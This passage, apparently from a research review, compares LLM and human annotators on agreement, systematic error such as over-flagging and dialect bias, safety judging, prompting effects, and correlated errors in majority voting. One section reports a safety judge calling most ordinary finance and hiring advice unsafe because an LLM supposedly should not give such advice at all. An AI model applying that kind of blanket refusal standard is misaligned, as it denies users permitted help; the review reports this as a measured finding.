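All four models scored higher than the students on all five tasks, though GPT-3.5-turbo's lead was not always significant. The three stronger models also beat the better half of the students when the researchers scored everyone on the same articles. The students came from a selective university, knew the country's politics and had passed attention checks, so Bermejo and colleagues consider them a stronger group than ordinary crowd workers.

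They were still not a strong group. Two people answered for each article, which makes it possible to see how often they matched:

| Question | Second expert matched the first | Two students matched |
|---|---|---|
| Does the article criticise the municipal government? | 91.4% | 58.1% |
| Who makes the criticism? | 84.3% | 36.7% |
| Who is the target? | 84.3% | 35.2% |

Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree on half of them on average. The students had no training, worked for course credit and spent a median of 17 minutes on three articles. They did better on their second article than on their first, so practice might have helped. The experts had discussed every task and agreed on what counted as a correct answer before they began.

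The 2024 models GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than untrained students but worse than the experts, who were the researchers who had designed the task. On the three tasks where everyone had the same instructions, both models matched the reference labels on at least 70% of articles, while the experts' initial agreement with each other ranged from 82% to 91%.

### Agreement with one expert and with a panel

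Many studies judge a model by whether its agreement with the reference labels is as high as the agreement between two people. This is an easier test than it looks. Suppose two experts each answer 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and adjudication then finds the right answer every time. The experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

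A model that is right on 80% of items will match the adjudicated labels 80% of the time. This is higher than the 74.5% agreement between the two experts, even though each expert is more accurate, at 85%. A fair comparison uses the model's agreement with one expert at a time, which is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 71%.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines how Reddit users react to legal advice written by AI. Two doctoral researchers in law sorted 89 reactions into ten kinds of stance and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.66. A model reached 0.74 against the labels they later settled on. The result is good, but it doesn't show that the model was better than either researcher, and 89 reactions across ten categories is a small sample.

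A model's lead over people can look much larger when it is compared with their majority vote than with individuals. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for studying AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often with tools. Three people and GPT-5.6-sol sorted steps of agents' work into six functions, such as planning, reasoning and checking. On 60 steps where people could not see the model's answer, the model agreed with individual people 76% of the time on average, and the people agreed with each other 63% of the time. The model agreed with the majority vote on 91% of the 55 steps that had one. Its lead is therefore 13 points in the fair comparison, which uses its agreement with individuals, and 28 points when its agreement with the majority is used instead.

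*LAMUS* (2026) compares a model's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. The task was to sort sentences from US court decisions into six categories, such as fact, rule and conclusion. Two people agreed on 87.3% of about 600 sentences, and the model agreed with them on 89.2% on average. A two-point gap means little in a sample of this size, but the model was about as consistent with the annotators as they were with each other. Its 89.2% is far above the 47% on legal passages in Tseng and colleagues' study, even though both tasks involve identifying what part of a court decision does. The two studies used different models, texts and standards. The *LAMUS* annotators worked from the same short definitions, while the other dataset compares models with the labels of legal professionals.

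Another common method is to add the model to a group of experts and see whether the group's agreement falls. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) did this with 24 research papers on microbes that may cause cancer. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano left the experts' agreement unchanged, while adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly lowered it. This method understates differences between the model and the experts, because many of the pairs in the enlarged group are still two experts. With five experts and one model, only five of the 15 pairs include the model. If the model agrees with experts 15 points less than they agree with each other, the group average falls by only five points. A test on 24 papers could miss a drop that small, although this one did detect the drop with the Gemini models.

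### Narrow criteria and overall verdicts in medicine

Two medical studies from June 2026 used models to mark other models' answers, and their results differ mainly because of the question asked. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators and GPT-5.4-mini checked answers against 3,864 specific criteria and agreed on 95.4% of them. This is raw agreement, so a good part of it may be due to chance. In both English and Chinese, agreement was lowest on criteria about combining information from different parts of the record or conversation.

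*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared overall verdicts instead. Six medical experts each used a reference answer to judge whether 200 free-text answers were correct, and their kappa with DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 0.649. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model relied more on overlap with the reference wording and often failed to catch answers that were wrong in context or off the point. A specific criterion makes this mistake less likely because someone has already decided which details matter.

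Even old models could do well on narrow questions. Bermejo and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 and trained biomedical annotators looked for reports of adverse effects in 10,000 Reddit posts about a cannabis product. The model and the annotators agreed on 94.4% of the posts. Judging by kappa, agreement appears far lower for the much newer DeepSeek model on exam answers, though kappa and percentage agreement are not directly comparable.

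### Labelling what AI agents did

Developers increasingly need labels for AI agents' transcripts, which can run to hundreds of steps. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol and two people check 42 transcripts of failed attempts for 17 types of error, such as repeating the same action without progress or ignoring a tool's result. Each pair of annotators could therefore be compared on 714 yes-or-no decisions.

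| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 86.8% | 0.47 (0.39 to 0.55) |
| Model and each person, average | 88.0% | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60) |

The model agreed with the two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was very good. Raw agreement was high, though mainly because most error types are absent from most transcripts. The model found 75% of the errors that one annotator marked but only 55% of those that the other marked, a difference hidden by the average. With only two annotators and no adjudication, we can't tell which of them was the better standard.

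Agreement is worse when the question is which step caused the failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in 47 failed runs of a coding agent, with 10 successful runs mixed in. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are closely related, gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs. The next closest pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, matched on only 21. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a background in software engineering labelled 30 of the failed runs and matched on 15.

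Shen and colleagues also checked the labels against a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They restarted the agent many times from different points in each failed run and measured how often it succeeded. If the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts from step 11 but only 10% from step 12, something went badly wrong in between. They then counted how many labels marked the point where the chance of success dropped most.

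| Annotator | Failed runs in which it named a step | Label at the largest drop | Successful runs marked as containing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 34 of 47 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 23 of 30 | 2 | 1 of 10 |

Only 7 of the OpenAI models' 162 labels were at the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. For about two thirds of the labels, the chance did not fall at the labelled step. The labels were therefore nearly useless for finding the cause of a failure, which is what people use such labels for. They may still have been correct answers to the question asked, because an agent's first mistake can be a real one that it usually goes on to correct, and so not the cause of the failure.

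The person did barely better than the models. One annotator can't represent all experts, but the result suggests that the task itself is hard. Someone reading a transcript can't see what the agent would have done next, so replacing the model with an expert would probably not help much. Rerunning the agent does help, but it took an average of 331 restarts per failed run.

### What predicts the gap

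Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gap in favour of people in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*. They built seven datasets with long guidelines and had five professional annotators label each item. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled the texts and a Qwen3 model labelled the images. The last column shows a system that makes several model calls, with prompts tuned on 200 labelled items per task.

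| Task | Categories | People | Model, plain prompt | Tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of disease information | 2 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| Image attribution | 3 | 94.1% | 49.1% | 86.4% |
| Match between image and text | 3 | 96.9% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Topic of social texts | 15 | 76.8% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| Medical terms in a text | 22 | 82.8% | 16.1% | 35.9% |
| Product images | 24 | 83.5% | 40.2% | 60.8% |
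| Billing scenarios | 31 | 94.7% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| Average | | 88.9% | 59.9% | 74.7% |

Part of the 29-point average gap comes from the scoring. A person's label counted as correct if it matched at least one of the other four annotators' labels, but a model's label had to match at least two of the five. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the main label for an item and otherwise picks a label nobody else picks. A person would then score 58%, and a model that labelled exactly like a sixth person would score 55%. The medical-terms task also exaggerates the gap, apparently because a label counted only if the full list of terms matched. On F1, which gives credit for each correct term, people scored 82 and the model 73. Without this task, the average gap falls to 23 points, which is still large.

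The number of categories is a poor predictor of the gap between models and people. The model was 45 points behind people on one task with three categories and 15 points behind on the task with 31. Tseng and colleagues' results were similar, with 86.5% on 32 types of contract clause and 47% on seven functions of a legal passage. The wording of a contract clause often makes its subject plain, so a long list of clause types may be easier than a short list of overlapping functions. Very fine categories are also hard for people. When the two law researchers who studied Reddit advice chose labels, their sets had an average overlap of 0.64 for the area of law (where 1 is identical) but only 0.36 for detailed types of risk.

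Conventions that the prompt doesn't convey seem to matter more. On image attribution, automatically rewriting the prompt using labelled examples raised a single model's score from 49.1% to 81.3%. The model could evidently do most of the task but had applied the wrong boundaries between categories. Ke and colleagues' annotators had practised on about 50 items per task and asked questions about confusing cases. Of this preparation, only the answers to their questions went into the guidelines. This explanation is consistent with the earlier study of tutoring transcripts, in which rewriting the codebook removed about seven points of apparent model error.

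The gap can disappear when people have no such advantage. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three doctoral students in political science answered yes-or-no questions about 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. They used only a written codebook and did not discuss difficult cases. Apart from one older, weaker model, the 13 LLMs agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the students much less often. Three further studies with more detailed, original codebooks gave the same result. The students knew political science but weren't specialists in all 14 subjects, and GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, had helped to draft the codebooks. The study shows that models can match careful, educated readers given the same instructions, but not that they can match specialists who have worked on a codebook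 for months.

A model can also do worse than an expert because it lacks context. A model that sees one paragraph of a legal decision may be unable to tell what the paragraph is for, however much law it knows. Letting the model look things up does not always solve the problem. In Hartmann's study, GPT-5 did worse on items that depended on the surrounding discussion when it could open the thread than when it could not. With a cautious prompt, it opened the thread for only 14 of the 34 items that needed it. With a freer prompt, it opened 106 threads, of which 28 were needed, and the extra material seems to have confused it. Newer models may search better, but a researcher who knows which context matters can put it in the prompt.

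Finally, a model may have seen a public dataset, with its labels, during training, which would inflate its score on that dataset but not on the researcher's own texts. *Coding with the machines* avoids this by testing models on newly coded events that extend an existing dataset beyond its public version. Tseng and colleagues used public datasets and did not test for this problem, so some of their scores may be too high, although the legal passages show that a public dataset does not guarantee a good result. Memorised labels probably do not explain the models' lead in the other two studies, because Hartmann used previously unpublished data and Bermejo and colleagues made their expert labels for the study, though the models may already have seen some of the Reddit comments and news articles.

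## Errors that lean in one direction

Accuracy measures how often a model is wrong, but not in which direction. Suppose a researcher uses a model to estimate what share of 10,000 comments is hateful, and the true share is 10%. If the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it correctly flags 900 of the 1,000 hateful comments and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 others. The model is 90% accurate, but half of its flags are wrong, and it estimates the hateful share at 18%.

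Other models could be just as accurate and give very different answers:

| Model | Hateful comments missed | Other comments wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 900 | 90% | 18% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 90% | 0% |

Model B gets the share right because its two kinds of error cancel out, although half of its flags are wrong, as are half of model A's. Labelling more comments would not correct model A's estimate, since it would still flag about 18% of a million comments. Errors that lean in one direction like this are called systematic. Model A flags too many comments because its 10% error rate applies to nine times as many non-hateful comments as hateful ones. To get the share right with the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 0.989.

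If a model makes errors at the same rates everywhere, comparisons survive in a weakened form. With model A, a true rise from 10% to 20% would look like a rise from 18% to 26%. Error rates that differ between groups do more damage. Suppose two equally large groups of authors both write hateful comments 10% of the time. The model's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for the first group and 0.85 for the second:

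first group: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5%

second group: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22.5%

The second group appears two thirds more hateful than the first, although the two do not differ. Overall accuracy is still 90%, and the false difference would carry over into any regression that used these labels.

Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, found that equally accurate models can give different estimates of how common a category is. They had four models label 2,459 YouTube replies as rational or not, using up to five prompts each. Most combinations of model and prompt matched the human coders on 84% or 85% of replies. Even so, all but four gave a share of rational replies that differed significantly from the human coders' share. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 labelled too few replies rational when the prompt followed the original codebook,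 while a prompt taken from another study's instructions led models to label more of them rational.

### Flagging too much

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) measured both kinds of error for three small open models. In the hate speech test, 43% of the 500 tweets were hateful according to the reference labels.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
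| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |

Mistral and Qwen missed few hateful tweets but flagged more than half of the non-hateful ones. Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets was exactly right because the 68 it missed were offset by 68 it wrongly flagged. These errors would not cancel out in an archive with a different share of hateful tweets. If 10% of the tweets had been hateful and the error rates had stayed the same, Zephyr's estimate would have been 28% and Mistral's 64%.

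The direction of the errors also depended on the category. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Mistral, which flagged hate speech freely, missed 31.2% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others. These figures suggest that leniency and overcorrection aren't fixed traits of a model, although Kotte calls Zephyr lenient and the other two models overcorrecting.

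Kotte suggests that these errors arise because developers train models to give socially acceptable answers, which could lead one model to avoid the hateful label and another to overuse it. The study can't confirm this because the three models differ in data, design and training. The prompt also left the labels "hate speech" and "non-hate" undefined, so some false alarms may come from models applying a broader definition of hate speech than the dataset's. All three models are small and several generations old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models.

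Over-flagging also occurs when the label carries no moral judgement. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a model decided whether generated medical texts stated that the patient had a particular sensitive diagnosis. A person who could not see the model's labels checked 300 texts. The model had marked 51 (17%) as stating the diagnosis, but the person accepted only 32 of these (10.7% of the texts) and found no others. The model still labelled about 94% of the texts correctly, which makes it a close real-life match for model A.

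The cause is clearer here than in the hate speech study. The model often inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone, although a text counted as positive only if it asserted the diagnosis. An annotator reviewed 1,084 positive labels that rested only on symptoms and found that 890 (82%) were wrong. Researchers can deal with such a specific error fairly easily, because they can pick out the affected labels and review only those.

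### Retreat to the neutral label

Kotte's models leaned the same way on a different task, deciding whether the author of a tweet was for abortion, against it or neither. By the reference labels, 67.5% of the 280 tweets were against abortion. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% as against, and Zephyr labelled 27.9%. The models therefore underestimated opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points, which made the majority position look like a minority one. They labelled many of the opposing tweets they missed as "none".

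The proposed cause is again training, which may teach models to sound balanced on contested subjects. If so, the effect should be weaker on uncontested subjects, but Kotte tested stance only on abortion. Models may also read more literally than people. A tweet can suggest opposition through a slogan or a religious phrase without stating a position, and a literal reader would label it "none". In the earlier study of arguments about the minimum wage, GPT-4o also chose "no argument" more often than the crowd workers, and a recheck found that it was often right. Nobody rechecked the abortion tweets, so errors in the reference labels could explain some of the gap, though 24 points is a lot to attribute to them.

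### Who seems to be writing or described

A model can also respond to clues about a person's identity. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, from nine organisations. For one of two experiments, Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 angry or frustrated messages in standard American English. Each was paired with a version of the same content in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the texts or their authors.

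| Question | Average change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

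This design needs no reference labels, because only the dialect differs between the two versions. The largest effects were on professionalism, but the changes in anger and toxicity are clearer errors, since the messages complained about the same things in both versions. Törnberg argues that there is no linguistic basis for calling the dialect less professional, though a codebook could define "professional tone" as the use of standard English. The study used few texts, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of nine grammatical features, so they may contain more dialect features than ordinary writing.

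Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar pattern with real tweets. They had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets and trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English into categories such as hate and abuse more often than tweets in standard English. They also wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless tweets in African American English, so specificity was lower for one group of authors, as in the two-group example above.

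In Törnberg's other experiment, the models read short introductions that were identical apart from the person's name, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." They then answered 39 questions about the person's character, abilities and circumstances. The effects were much smaller. Compared with names typical of white Americans, names typical of Black Americans raised the share of people described as aggressive by only 1.2 points on average. The share rose in 18 of the 19 models, but the change was statistically significant in only one. The same names lowered ratings of self-discipline by 6 points, significantly so in seven models. Overall, 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant after correction for the number of tests. It would be surprising for so many models to lean the same way by chance, but their results are not independent, because the models probably learned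 from much of the same text.

The largest average effect went the other way. All 19 models rated people with Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and the difference was significant in 12 of them. The models also rated people with Black names 3.1 points higher on average than people with white names, while real employers in the United States tend to call back applicants with Black names less often. Törnberg suggests that models absorb stereotypes from their training data, and that developers then overcorrect the most closely watched one, hiring discrimination by name. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not compare models before and after such a correction.

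These introductions also contain almost no evidence about the questions, so a model that must guess whether someone who enjoys quiet evenings is aggressive has little besides the name to base its answer on. The name may matter less when the text describes what the person did. Still, a bias of a few points is serious in a study looking for group differences of that size.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models with trained sociologists at annotating interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours discussed their hopes for their children. The models' errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed, so comparisons between kinds of families would have been misleading. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels showed much less of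 this bias. Ashwin and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little text about such communities. But the concepts were also subtle and the interviews were machine-translated, and the study can't separate these possible causes.

The best contrary evidence comes from comparing models with different groups of annotators. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) collected over 75,000 labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and checked whether the models agreed more with annotators of one gender, race or level of education. The probability of agreement ranged only from 0.46 to 0.55 across groups, and the favoured group changed with the dataset. For example, the models agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness,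 but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. The amount of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted whether a model would agree with any one of them much better than their demographics did.

These three models did not consistently agree more with one group of annotators than with another. This fits with the dialect results, because Brown and colleagues compared groups of annotators, while Törnberg varied the apparent author of the text. A model could agree equally often with Black and white annotators and still misjudge messages written in one dialect.

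### The model's own idea of a concept

A model may rely on an idea of the concept that it learned in training, although researchers usually assume that it applies the definition in the prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, give the example of the comment "you are awful at this". It could be toxic under a codebook for online games, because it insults another player, but it would not count under a codebook for hate speech, because it does not target a protected group. A model with a broad idea of toxicity would flag too many comments under the hate speech codebook. This may be what happened in Kotte, where "hate speech" was undefined.

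*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, and scored how closely each answer resembled the definitions used in six datasets. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to that dataset's definition tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.62). Models that could reproduce more of a dataset's text from memory had no such advantage.

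This is only moderate support for the idea. The analysis controlled for differences between datasets but not in the models' general ability, so better models may both write fuller definitions and label more accurately. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational.

A more direct test gave the models a definition from the wrong dataset. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the models flagged too few texts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With the two broadest definitions of toxicity, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. So the models do respond to the definition, and a badly chosen one changes the estimated prevalence. Accuracy changed less, from 82.0% with the right definition to 76.4% with the worst of the wrong ones, and one wrong definition did slightly better than the right one, at 82.6%. A definition seems to shift a model's existing concept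 of toxicity without replacing it. The models also reported about the same confidence (between 85% and 91% on average) whichever definition they had, so their confidence did not indicate that a definition was wrong.

### Judging the safety of AI answers

AI developers often use one model to judge whether another model's answers are safe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. In 300 of the requests, the user wanted advice in a regulated field such as finance, or a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. Another 56 requests involved violence, crime or other obvious dangers. The judges' agreement on whether the English answers were safe, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for the obvious dangers but −0.04, no better than chance,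 for the advice and decisions.

Much of this disagreement may come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice at all. If the other five judges had called every answer safe and Haiku had called 80% unsafe, pairs of judges would have agreed 73% of the time on average, close to the observed 74%. The judges may therefore have differed mainly over what "safe" means, which is a gap in the codebook. The study had no expert labels, so it can't show which judges were wrong.

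Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of the judgments made by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The answers it judged often stated a credit score or a hiring decision without any warning, and the judge did not flag the omission. It called one such answer safe in English but unsafe in a Hindi translation. The researchers suspect that the judge is better at detecting what a text contains than what it leaves out. This is plausible, but the evidence is a small selection of one model's judgments in two languages.

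A model can catch most subtle harm but also flag much that is harmless. For *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether the counsellor's replies in 100 mental health conversations were harmful. The model found most of the replies that they considered harmful, with a recall of 91.5% to 95.2%, depending on whether the standard was one expert or both. But its kappa with the experts was only 0.33 to 0.39, so it must also have flagged many replies that they considered harmless. For example, if 80% of the conversations were harmful, a model that flagged 93% of those and 62% of the rest would have a kappa of about 0.35.

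The balance between the two kinds of error depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. In that study, the model rated severity from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more counted as harmful. A threshold of 3 would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *Who Judges the Judges?*, which compared seven safety judges on answers to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. No judge both caught the most unsafe answers and raised the fewest false alarms. The best choice of judge therefore depends on whether a missed unsafe answer or a false alarm is worse.

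### What prompting changes

Kotte tried four prompts on each task. The first only stated the task, the second described the model as a responsible assistant committed to safety and fairness, the third called it a "deterministic text-classification function", and the fourth asked it to reason briefly before answering. The table gives the estimated percentages.

| | Task only | Safety | Function | Reasoning | Reference |
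|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against abortion: Zephyr | 27.9 | 25.0 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 67.5 |
| Against abortion: Mistral | 43.9 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 53.9 | 67.5 |
| Against abortion: Qwen2.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 | 67.5 |
| Hate speech: Zephyr | 43.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 | 47.0 | 43.0 |
| Hate speech: Mistral | 75.2 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Hate speech: Qwen2.5 | 70.6 | 68.6 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 43.0 |

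No prompt corrected the lean in every model. Reasoning brought Mistral closer to the reference on both tasks but worsened Qwen's estimate of opposition to abortion. The safety prompt improved that estimate for Qwen but worsened it for Mistral. A researcher using only Mistral could have reported that 37% or 54% of the tweets opposed abortion, depending on which reasonable prompt they chose.

Zephyr's hate speech results show why the estimated share of hateful tweets is not enough on its own to judge a model's labels. With reasoning, the model missed 43 hateful tweets instead of 68, and its false alarms fell from 68 to about 63. Although it made fewer errors of both kinds, they no longer cancelled out, so the estimate went from exactly right to four percentage points too high.

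Casanova and colleagues tested more informative prompts, which included the dataset's definition, labelled examples or both. These prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made when given just the category name, and 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence. The models started with about 20 errors per 100 texts, so correcting a third of them should have raised accuracy by about seven points. The best type of prompt raised average accuracy by less than two points, from 80.3% to 82.0%, so the new prompts must also have introduced errors that offset most of the corrections.

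Drawing attention to a possible bias can make it worse. When Okpala and Cheng mentioned the dialect in the prompt, more tweets in African American English were assigned to the negative categories.

Prompts help more when they supply a missing rule. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement both among people and between people and models. In the earlier image attribution task, a rewritten prompt took one model from 49% to 81%. A researcher who finds that errors lean in one direction should therefore read the wrong labels and look for a rule that would have prevented them, such as "symptoms alone do not count". A general instruction to be fair or neutral is much less likely to work.

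### Checking for a lean

Human coders' errors also lean in one direction. In the screening example from the first section, two reviewers disagreed about five studies, and the same reviewer wanted to include all five. Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which annotators' backgrounds affected how they labelled subjective content. Even before LLMs existed, classifiers flagged African American English too often. If the reference labels share a model's bias, scoring the model against them will make it look unbiased. A team of coders at least mixes several people's biases, while a single model applies the same bias to the whole archive.

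A model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make errors that go mostly in one direction. If it matches a person on 90% of texts, it could have flagged all of the other 10% when the person flagged none of them. Choosing the model with the best F1 does not solve the problem. When Stolwijk and colleagues compared satire with other news videos, models with a higher F1 did not come closer to the human coders' result, and for rationality they were further from it.

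Researchers need to report the share of true cases that the model missed and the share of other items that it wrongly flagged, for each category and each subgroup they plan to compare. They should also compare the model's estimated prevalence with the prevalence in the human labels. This comparison needs a random sample, or weights that correct for how they chose the sample. If they deliberately picked equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments, the raw share of hateful comments in the sample is not an estimate of the share in the archive.

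Kotte recommends first checking 50 to 100 items spread across the categories. A sample of that size is enough to reveal a very large lean. For example, Mistral would have wrongly flagged about 30 of 50 non-hateful tweets. But the sample is too small for comparing subgroups. Researchers need about 140 non-hateful comments from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a specificity of 0.95 and one of 0.85. They would need thousands to detect an effect of one or two points, like many of those for names.

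Researchers can test without human labels whether names or dialect affect a model's labels. They can take texts from their own archive, change only the name or the dialect, and run the model on both versions. If the codebook makes those features irrelevant, both versions should get the same label.

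## Errors that several models share

To avoid relying on one model's bias, many researchers have several models label each item and take the majority label, as projects with human annotators often do. Whether voting works as well for models depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### The argument for voting

The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which has two premises. Each annotator is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, so one annotator's mistake on an item makes another's no more likely. If both premises hold, the majority is more accurate than its members and improves as the panel grows. Suppose three annotators each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

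0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Five such annotators would reach 94.2% and nine would reach 98.0%. Without independence, the gain can disappear or become a loss. In each row of this table, the three annotators still make 20 errors each on 100 items:

| How the errors fall | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| No two annotators err on the same item | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 89.6% |
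| All three always err together | 80% |
| Exactly two always err together | 70% |

The first premise, that each model is right more than half the time, can also be true overall but false for some kinds of item. Suppose three models each label 95% of plain comments correctly but only 35% of sarcastic ones, and a quarter of the comments are sarcastic. Each model is then 80% accurate. Even if their errors are independent within each kind of comment, majority voting raises accuracy on plain comments to 99.3% but lowers it on sarcastic ones to 28.2%, which gives 81.5% overall.

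### How often models err together

Two good models agree on most items because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
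| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same developer matched more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also matched more often, by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. This may be because the questions good models miss mostly have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which would lead them all to the same wrong answer. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

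This measure doesn't show how often two models get the same item wrong, and it can't be used when there are only two labels, because two models that are both wrong always agree. Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to annotation, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated with one another at about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings, since an odd human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

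In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. These results are only indirect evidence about annotation, because the models were answering questions without a codebook to supply the definitions.

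The researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The average model scored about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who did not know which model was best would have gained from voting. But the gain was much smaller than the theorem predicts for models with independent errors, since a vote among 15 such models at this accuracy would have scored about 98%.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. However, 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore poor evidence that a better way of combining the models' answers could recover the correct ones. Some of the shared failures were due to faults in the test. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document missing from the prompt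 or on a very recent court ruling, and one contained contradictory figures. In annotation, a missing rule or context could mislead every model in the same way.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested voting on an actual labelling task. Nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each pair was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

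| | Observed | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | about 94% |
| Items that all nine models got wrong | 51 | fewer than 1 |
| Unanimous labels that were wrong | 9.1% | about 0.02% |

The best single model scored 71.8%, so eight more models added almost nothing. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. These comparisons somewhat favour the single model, because identifying the best one requires reference labels.

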